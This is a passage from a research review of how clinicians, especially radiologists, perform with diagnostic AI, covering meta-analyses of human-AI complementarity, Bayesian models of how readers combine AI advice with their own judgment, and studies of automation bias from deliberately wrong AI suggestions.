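The experiments used different measures of performance, such as accuracy or time, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If unaided doctors get 70% of cases right on average, assisted doctors get 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same improvement would give a g of about 1 if the standard deviation were only 5 points, so readers need the standard deviation to convert g into a number of missed diagnoses.

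On average, the teams outperformed people alone (g = +0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than their best member (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They therefore achieved augmentation but not complementarity on average. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the teams would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than their best member.

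The estimate comparing teams with their best member is fairly robust, since it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one paper was left out. The estimate of how much AI helps people may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the best member.

The results depended heavily on which member was stronger.

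| Best member | Number of results | Team against people alone | Team against best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| All results | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |

(When people are the best member, both columns make the same comparison. The figures differ slightly because of how the statistical model pools the data. Analysed separately, those 121 results give +0.39 for both.)

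A strong AI therefore helped people more than a weak one did, but people working with a strong AI usually did worse than the AI alone. The pneumothorax study fits this pattern, which should become more common as diagnostic software improves, unless people also get better at using it.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI.

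A rough calculation, which assumes that people and the AI made their mistakes independently, supports this explanation. When only one of them was right, the hotel team chose correctly about 60% of the time, but would have been right 69% of the time by always following the AI. The bird team chose correctly about 86% of the time, whereas people who always kept their own answer would have been right 61% of the time. The bird team therefore had a lower baseline to beat and also seems to have chosen much better.

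Despite the average of −0.23, many teams outperformed their best member. Among the 315 results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, Vaccaro and colleagues counted 175 (56%) in which the team did worse than its best member and 140 in which it did better.

### Results by type of task and display

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared experiments with different tasks and different ways of presenting the AI's output. In a decision task, people choose among options or give a number, as they do in most diagnoses. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text.

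| Kind of experiment | Average g against best member | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision task | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation task | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI gave an explanation | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| AI gave no explanation | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI displayed its confidence | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| AI did not display its confidence | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
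| Task used images | +0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |
| Answer was yes or no | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |

Teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, although their gain over their best member on creation tasks could be due to chance. Explanations made almost no difference on average. Teams that saw the AI's confidence came closer to their best member, but this difference could also be due to chance. Confidence helped the mixed pairs in Steyvers and colleagues' study much more, perhaps because a statistical model used the ratings there, while people in these experiments had to interpret them themselves.

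The last two rows suggest different results for a radiologist deciding whether a scan shows cancer. Teams working with images roughly matched their best member, while teams giving yes-or-no answers did much worse than theirs. Vaccaro and colleagues examined one factor at a time, so their analysis can't separate the effect of images from the effects of other features those experiments shared. For example, teams using deep learning, the usual technology for reading images, also roughly matched their best member (−0.02), while teams using simpler models did much worse (−0.59).

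### Limits of the averages for medicine

The experiments differed so much that the overall average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform. About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the best member came from real differences between results rather than sampling error. Doctors took part in some experiments, but 164 of the 370 results came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and others came from students. The average for that comparison was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. This is some reason to expect the same problem among doctors, though not all of the experts were doctors.

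Pooling also can't correct for the narrow range of designs tested. In over 95% of the teams, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on its analysis of each patient before it made the assessment. With this feedback, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves. The average effect for the three experiments was +0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helped or hurt.

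Vaccaro and colleagues also identified the best member from the same scores they then compared with the team's, which biases the comparison against the team. If a doctor and an AI are both truly 80% accurate, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score will average about 81.1%. A team that was also 80% accurate would then seem to fall short by about a point. This bias matters most when the members are nearly equal. It can't explain the gains of teams in which people outperformed the AI, because it makes those gains look smaller.

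### Newer experiments with generative AI

The AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis all date from before mid-2023, and few were generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. An AI from a different developer then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the inclusion decisions based on titles and abstracts and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

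By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier meta-analysis. As before, teams outperformed people alone (+0.53) but fell short of their best member (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20, which was still statistically significant. Better technology had therefore not eliminated this shortfall, at least in published experiments, which probably lag behind the newest models.

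Only 171 of the 1,955 results could show whether a team beat its best member, because the rest came from experiments that did not report how the AI performed alone. Teams that divided the work did better relative to their best member than teams that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test, because they examined many factors and the experiments differed in other ways.

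### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and 30 cases. At the rate of human-AI disagreement in the earlier 1,000-case example, 30 cases would include only about six disagreements.

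Ten of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants learned the right answer, nearly always after every case. The tasks included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, judging the sentiment of beer and Amazon reviews, answering law-school admission questions, screening baggage X-rays, predicting basketball games, sorting recyclables, translating computer code, and classifying images of leaves and livers. Of these, only classifying liver images was close to medical diagnosis.

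Berger and colleagues compared experiments with and without this feedback. The table shows the average g for teams compared with their best member, and the range that has a 95% probability under their statistical model.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

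The evidence that feedback helped overall is weak. It is stronger for teams that also received explanations, where the estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and there was no sign that feedback helped or hurt teams without them. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI is trustworthy. This might be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original analysis, which averaged across teams with and without feedback.

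I would be wary of relying on this finding alone as a reason to give doctors feedback. Only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations, and they come from four papers, so some other feature of those experiments could be responsible. No experiment compared teams that received feedback with otherwise identical teams that didn't. The published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious than the preprint and says such experiments are necessary.

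Berger and colleagues also examined three experiments that had published data on every case. Participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had useful signals to learn from. Because most papers report only an average over all cases, a team that began badly but ended well could appear to have failed. Feedback in medicine, however, is often slow or absent. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer years later or never, so a benefit found with immediate feedback may not occur in a clinic.

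### Whether complementarity is the right test

Complementarity does not account for the cost of achieving it, so Ferrario and colleagues propose calling a gain efficient only if the improvement per unit of cost exceeds a minimum set by the institution. Suppose a team makes 3 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the AI alone, and the doctor spends two minutes on each case. The doctor then spends about 33 hours on every 1,000 cases, or 11 hours for each error avoided. A hospital would be right to use those hours differently if doing so would prevent more errors.

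Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability. A team that beat its best member last year might not after a software update or a change in its patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, along with proper validation, training and continued monitoring. A team can also be reliable without complementarity. A doctor who always followed an AI that is never wrong would be perfectly reliable, but couldn't outperform the AI. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

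A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis raised a related objection, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people insist on human involvement in fields such as radiology because they fear rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this was important and added a recommendation that researchers weight errors by their consequences.

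A team that falls short of its best member can still harm patients, whatever the hospital's reasons for using it. In the earlier example, the clinician using AI got 845 of 1,000 cases right and the AI alone got 850, so a net five more patients received a wrong diagnosis than if she had copied the AI. The team also costs more than the AI alone, because the hospital pays for her time.

The best defence of a team that performs worse than its AI alone is that the clinician prevents the most dangerous errors. If so, the team could beat the AI when researchers weight each error by the harm it causes, which would be complementarity on a better measure. But the typical experiment can't show this, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a set of 30.

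## Experiments with radiologists reading with and without AI

The experiments in the meta-analyses measured how well teams did, but few show how people combined the AI's answer with their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford University's hospital. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several findings. The main analysis covers two of these findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest.

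### Design of the experiment

Radiologists saw each X-ray in one of four forms: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert uses only the image, so only the radiologist could use the history. For instance, a cloudy area is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, which raises the chance of cancer.

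Agarwal and colleagues used three experimental designs. For each finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each form, none of them twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients in all four forms, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
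| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

Memory can't distort the results of Design 1, but that design doesn't show how the same radiologist reads the same patient with and without the AI. Design 2 does, provided that the radiologists forget the AI's output between sessions. They seem to have forgotten it, because their estimates moved towards the AI's when its output was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Design 3 doesn't depend on forgetting, but any improvement could come from taking a second look rather than from the AI.

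Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, saw 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

The reference standard came from five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who read all the X-rays with the clinical histories. A finding counted as present if the average of their five probability estimates was above 50%. By this standard, the two main findings were present about 15% of the time.

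### Average results

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a formula that combined the AI's probabilities with those of unaided radiologists who had the clinical history. The formula's AUC was 0.88, so there was room for radiologists and the AI together to outperform either alone.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Agarwal and colleagues measured performance by the gap between the probability a radiologist assigned to a finding and the reference standard. A radiologist who gives 30% is off by 70 points if the finding is present and by 30 points if it is absent. With only the X-ray, the average gap was 22.6 points. Clinical history reduced the gap by 4.0%, or about 0.9 points. The AI's output increased it by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The increase could therefore be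 chance, but an improvement of more than about half a point is unlikely.

On average, therefore, the radiologists were no more accurate with the AI than without it. Since the AI was more accurate than most of them, most were probably still less accurate with its help than it was alone.

Seeing the AI's output brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it and added about 4% to their time per patient. Their performance did not change on average because the AI helped on some X-rays and did harm on others. Radiologists who saw its output did better than those who didn't when it gave a finding a probability below 20%. When the probability was in the middle of the range, they did worse, both in their estimates and in their decisions about follow-up.

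The effect also depended on the radiologists' own confidence. The AI helped when they had been unsure without it and hurt when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is less certain than the pattern by AI probability, because a radiologist's estimates vary between readings, while the AI's output for a given X-ray is always the same. A radiologist who happens to put the probability of a finding at 2% the first time will probably give a higher estimate the next time, even without an AI.

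### How the radiologists combined two opinions

An ideal Bayesian would not do worse on average after seeing an uncertain prediction. To work out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to their answers:

log(posterior odds) = *b* × AI evidence + *d* × own evidence

Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.43. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

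The posterior odds come from the probability a radiologist gives after seeing the AI's output. Her own evidence is the log odds of the probability she gives without it, which already reflects how common the finding is. The AI evidence is the log of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the AI's output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. The weight *b* describes how strongly she responds to the AI evidence, and *d* how strongly she responds to her own. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means that *b* is larger.

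The right likelihood ratio depends on what the radiologist already knows. Because she and the AI look at the same X-ray, she should compare only patients whose X-rays look equally suspicious to her, some with the finding and some without. Among those patients, the AI's output might add little information about who has the finding. Signal dependence neglect is the mistake of using the ratio for all patients, which would be correct if the AI's evidence were independent of hers.

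Agarwal and colleagues fitted several versions of the equation to data from the 68 radiologists in Designs 2 and 3, who read the same cases with and without the AI. The version with signal dependence neglect fitted best, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. An ideal Bayesian would account for signal dependence, and both *b* and *d* would equal 1.

For example, suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 30%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. The AI's estimate corresponds to odds 3.8 times those at the base rate. Raising 3.8 to the power of 0.26, the weight on the AI's estimate, gives 1.4. Raising the radiologist's odds of 0.43 to the power of 0.88, the weight on her estimate, gives 0.47. Multiplying 1.4 by 0.47 gives odds of about 0.67, or a probability of 40%.

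| | Probability of the finding |
|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the AI's output | 30% |
| Radiologist after seeing it, according to the fitted equation | 40% |
| Ideal Bayesian, if the AI adds nothing new | 30% |
| Ideal Bayesian, if the AI's evidence is independent | 62% |

The radiologist's revised estimate of 40% is too low if the AI's evidence is independent of hers, but too high if the AI is responding to the same shadow that led to her initial estimate of 30%. She can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still give it too much on a particular X-ray.

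A shift in a radiologist's probability estimate could easily change the patient's care. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability that the finding is present is above about 33%. If her estimate rose from 30% to 40%, she would switch to recommending follow-up, although she may have learned nothing new.

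### Why underweighting alone can't explain the harm

Suppose instead that the AI adds new information and the correct probability after seeing its output is 50%. A radiologist who understands the overlap but gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 would move from 30% to 35%. If her threshold for follow-up is 33%, she now orders it, as an ideal Bayesian would. If her threshold is 45%, she still doesn't order it, so she misses the benefit of the AI but does no worse than she would without it.

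If a radiologist gives her own evidence its full weight but underweights the AI, her new estimate always falls between her original estimate and the correct one. It can cross a decision threshold only if the correct estimate crosses it too. Underweighting the AI, known as automation neglect, can therefore waste good advice, but by itself it can't make her decisions worse on average.

Signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's estimate as independent of her own, can move a radiologist past the correct estimate or even in the wrong direction. Suppose she estimates 30% and the AI gives 20%, but the AI usually gives 40% for X-rays that look like this one to her. The 20% is then lower than she should expect, so she should lower her estimate. But it is higher than the base rate of 15%, so if she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead.

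This explains why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have given lower ones. A version of the equation with automation neglect alone also predicted lower probabilities, and it predicted that the AI would help across the whole range of its predictions.

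Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' unaided readings by what would happen if the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent. The table shows by how many points the gap between their estimates and the reference standard changed with the AI. Negative numbers mean the gap narrowed.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Radiologists | Ideal Bayesian |
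|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The radiologists improved in the first group and got worse in the others, as signal dependence neglect predicts. The fitted equation correctly predicted the directions of these changes but not their sizes. For example, it predicted an improvement of only 1.8 points in the first group.

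Averaged over all readings, an ideal Bayesian would have reduced the gap by nearly 8 points, or about a third. Some of this reduction would come from correcting the radiologists' estimates rather than from the AI, since they gave an average probability of 23% to findings that were present about 15% of the time.

### How secure the two biases are

The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after recalibrating the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted best, but *b* rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and *d* fell from 0.88 to 0.64. With this recalibration, the radiologists appear to have given the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own. The large difference between the original values of *b* and *d*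 therefore depends on using the radiologists' stated probabilities without recalibrating them.

To estimate what the AI added, Agarwal and colleagues had to assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything she saw that overlaps with the AI's evidence. If she noticed something that those probabilities don't reflect, the estimate of the overlap could be wrong. They registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

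Another possible explanation is that radiologists fear being sued for a missed finding, so they raise their estimates when the AI rates a finding as likely but never lower them when it rates one as unlikely. This doesn't fit the data, since the radiologists lowered their estimates on average when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely.

The harm from uncertain predictions appears directly in the comparison of X-rays read with and without the AI, so it doesn't depend on the equation. Amin and colleagues assumed in their model that the doctor counts shared clues twice, and this experiment is good evidence that professional radiologists do something similar.

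### Objections to the experiment

The reference standard is only expert opinion because many chest findings have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged. Where definitive tests do exist, patients with clear results seldom have them.

Agarwal and colleagues tried several other standards. They used the consensus of the other participants, used the experts' average probability without rounding it to yes or no, dropped the cases on which the experts were unsure, and lowered the threshold for a finding from 50% to 30%. Under these standards, the AI's effect on the average gap ranged from a small improvement of 0.6 points to a deterioration of 1.9 points.

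The AI's lead over the radiologists is less robust. It beat 78% of them by the main standard, but 61% when only the clear cases counted, and between 43% and 48% when the participants' own consensus was the standard. That consensus may favour the participants, since they could share habits that the Mount Sinai experts don't have. Still, it is unclear whether the AI or a typical radiologist was the better member of the team. The formula that combined both did better than the AI alone by all these standards, though only barely on the clear cases.

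CheXpert, the AI in the experiment, dates from 2019, and no reanalysis can show how radiologists would use a newer system. The experiment does, however, include findings on which the AI was stronger or weaker. CheXpert beat 89% of the radiologists at detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but only 43% at detecting a pneumothorax. Across 13 findings together, its output made almost no difference to the average gap.

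In the 2024 meta-analysis, stronger AIs helped people more but were also harder for the human-AI team to outperform. The same would probably be true of newer software for chest X-rays.

**The radiologists seem to have read carefully even though they weren't treating real patients.** Agarwal and colleagues compared them with the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for the hospital, and each group disagreed with the reference standard about 19% of the time. Giving some participants the chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Most participants worked for companies that read X-rays remotely, so they were used to reading on a screen for a distant hospital.

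The study also differed from a clinic in that none of the patients had an earlier X-ray. In practice, earlier X-rays are often an important source of information that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether training or longer experience with the AI would correct the radiologists' mistakes.

### Which radiologists benefit

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could give the AI only to them.

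Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to do this, using 140 radiologists from the same experiment and 15 diagnostic tasks. The AI's average effect on a radiologist's error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points. Their unaided errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each radiologist read a limited number of X-rays.

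The radiologists had between 1 and 45 years' experience, about a quarter specialised in chest radiology, and just over half had used AI tools before (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*). Yu and colleagues used these three characteristics to predict who would benefit from AI. The half predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09, so the prediction failed. A perfect prediction would have separated a half that improved by 0.47 points from a half that got worse by 0.36.

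A radiologist's unaided skill did not reliably predict how much AI helped her. The weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most when Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same X-rays, but bad luck on the unaided readings would make a radiologist look both less skilled and more improved by AI. Yu and colleagues therefore measured skill on some patients and improvement on others, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

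This objection applies less to the pneumothorax study, in which junior radiographers gained the most, because Ho and colleagues grouped readers by training rather than by score. The study's weakest readers were also much less skilled than most professional radiologists, so both results could be right.

The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more than the radiologists' characteristics. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists benefited more when the AI's errors were smaller, both across all tasks combined and on half of the individual findings.

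In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and also measured how well they knew their own accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from the AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar gaps.

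Radiologists' average accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. Gains differed between radiologists by about as much. A radiologist whose gap was one standard deviation smaller than average gained an extra 0.49 points, and one whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained an extra 0.69. Accuracy is high mainly because most of the findings are rare, so a radiologist who never reported any of them would also be right more than 90% of the time.

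There is only fragile evidence that people who know how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to accept advice, though the idea is plausible. The relationship between the gap in radiologists' confidence and accuracy and their benefit from AI was not statistically significant in Design 1 or Design 2 alone, or in a subsample of 140 radiologists. It also lost significance when Martin measured calibration separately at different levels of confidence. This test is more demanding because a radiologist who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones could have an average gap of zero. Martin also notes that these associations don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

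### Multi-reader multi-case studies

Most tests of AI in radiology are much smaller than this experiment and have a different purpose. They usually use a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several radiologists read a set of scans with and without the AI. Researchers need several readers because a single reader might be unusually good or bad, and many cases because some scans are much harder than others. The statistical analysis accounts for both kinds of variation, so the margin of error applies to similar radiologists and patients outside the study.

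*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 of these studies. The median study had between five and six readers and about 160 patients. On average, about half of the patients had cancer. Most studies separated the two readings by a week to six months so that readers would forget the scans. In four studies, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and could then change their answer.

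In the 23 studies that Zhao and colleagues could pool, sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. These results are much better than Agarwal and colleagues', although Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies. The studies also involved different diseases and AI systems, so there is no single obvious reason for the difference.

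Zhao and colleagues did not compare assisted readers with the AI alone, so their pooled results, like the fetal ultrasound study, can show only augmentation, meaning that readers do better with AI than without it.

Researchers could usually test for complementarity with little extra work, since they already have the AI's output for every scan that readers saw with its help. But many of these studies are meant to find out whether radiologists should use a product. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the diagnostic AI that US regulators approve usually supports a doctor rather than working alone, so its maker mainly has to show that doctors do better with it. A study with enough readers to show this may still be too small to determine whether doctors using the AI beat the AI alone.

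Reviews that pool such studies have the same limitation. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), as its title suggests, is about whether AI helps physicians. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), which covers a three-dimensional form of mammography, also includes AI working alone. It found no significant improvement when junior or senior radiologists used AI.

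### A more favourable result with brain tumours

In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists and an AI alone and combined in two ways. In one, the radiologist saw the AI's output and made the decision. In the other, a formula adjusted the AI's answer using the radiologist's.

The task was to predict whether part of a brain tumour would light up on an MRI scan after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent. Doctors would like to avoid the injection in some patients, such as those with allergies or kidney disease. Eleven radiologists each read 100 scans taken without gadolinium, half of them from patients whose tumours lit up after the injection. The reference standard came from the same patients' scans after the injection, which are stronger evidence than a panel's opinion of the original scan.

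Ruffle and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.698 | 0.658 to 0.739 |
| Radiologists who saw the AI's output | 0.743 | 0.711 to 0.775 |
| AI alone | 0.824 | 0.774 to 0.874 |
| AI with radiologists' input | 0.841 | 0.791 to 0.891 |

(The sensitivities and specificities that they report for radiologists imply slightly lower figures, 0.66 alone and 0.73 with the AI, but the order is the same.)

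When the radiologists made the decision, eight of the 11 improved with the AI, but, as usual, they still did much worse on average than the AI alone. They always read the scans without the AI first and then again with it in the same week, so some of the improvement could come from the second reading, as in Design 3 of the chest X-ray experiment. The second reading could also explain part of the fall in reading time, from 46 seconds per scan to 31.

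The formula did achieve complementarity, but only by a small margin. It used the radiologist's yes-or-no answer and her confidence from 1 to 10. Ruffle and colleagues tried different settings on some of the readings to choose how much weight to give these and how uncertain the AI had to be before they counted, then tested the result on others. Compared with the AI alone, specificity rose from 0.727 to 0.779, while sensitivity fell from 0.920 to 0.910. For 100 patients, half of them with tumours that light up, this means about two fewer mistakes.

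Ruffle and colleagues conclude that an AI supported by a radiologist offers patients the greatest benefit, but the AUC rose only from 0.908 to 0.914. A gain that small could be chance. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, although this doesn't settle the matter, since both results come from the same scans. The study provides stronger evidence that the AI alone did better than the radiologists it was assisting.

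## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

In an ordinary reader study, the AI may make only a few mistakes, often on cases that are also hard for people. A doctor who gets such a case wrong may have followed the AI, or may have been wrong anyway. Some researchers therefore decide in advance when the advice will be wrong, either by picking cases that a real system got wrong or by changing the system's output. If they also know how clinicians judge the same cases without the advice, they can measure overreliance, or following wrong AI advice when one's own judgment would have been right.

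Researchers choose how accurate the AI is in these experiments, so comparing the team with its best member reveals little about real teams. The experiments are more useful for showing how working with an AI leads clinicians to make errors they would not have made alone.

### Missing marks on mammograms

The early evidence comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases about equally well with and without CAD. The researchers assembled 60 new cases, including 30 with cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of those cancers. Twenty readers from the trial judged the new cases with CAD and found only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that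 the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD, and those readers found 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that CAD marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

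The two groups differed most on the cancers with no marks. But Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when CAD had marked the cancer correctly. These readers may have been stricter about whom to recall. Their odds of recalling a woman were about half those of the other group in four of the rows, and less than a third for unmarked cancers. Greater strictness could therefore explain much of the difference between the groups, though probably not all of the drop on unmarked cancers.

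Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the original trial to look for gains and losses that its average result didn't show. They scored each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones, only 4 of which CAD had marked.

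Six readers and 15 cancers make just 90 readings, so the loss is about 13 readings. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing where CAD seemed to help and hurt. They measured skill on the same unaided readings they compared with the aided ones, so luck could have exaggerated the loss. They doubt that luck mattered much, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. But when Yu and colleagues corrected for such luck, they found no reliable link between skill and benefit from AI.

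### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

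| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so these gaps combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

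The inexperienced radiologists got 80% of cases right when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. They seem to have followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, with little ability to tell them apart. At these rates, the three groups, from least to most experienced, would have got about 62%, 64% and 71% of the 40 mammograms right, while copying every suggestion would have given 70%. Only the five very experienced radiologists could tell when to disagree with the AI well enough to match its accuracy.

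Researchers have found the same problem outside mammography. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) found that good AI could help non-expert clinicians, but that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with advice from systematically biased AI models. According to *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), the biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation could in principle reveal that a model is relying on the wrong features, but the clinician still has to notice this and act on it.

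### Real mistakes by a commercial system

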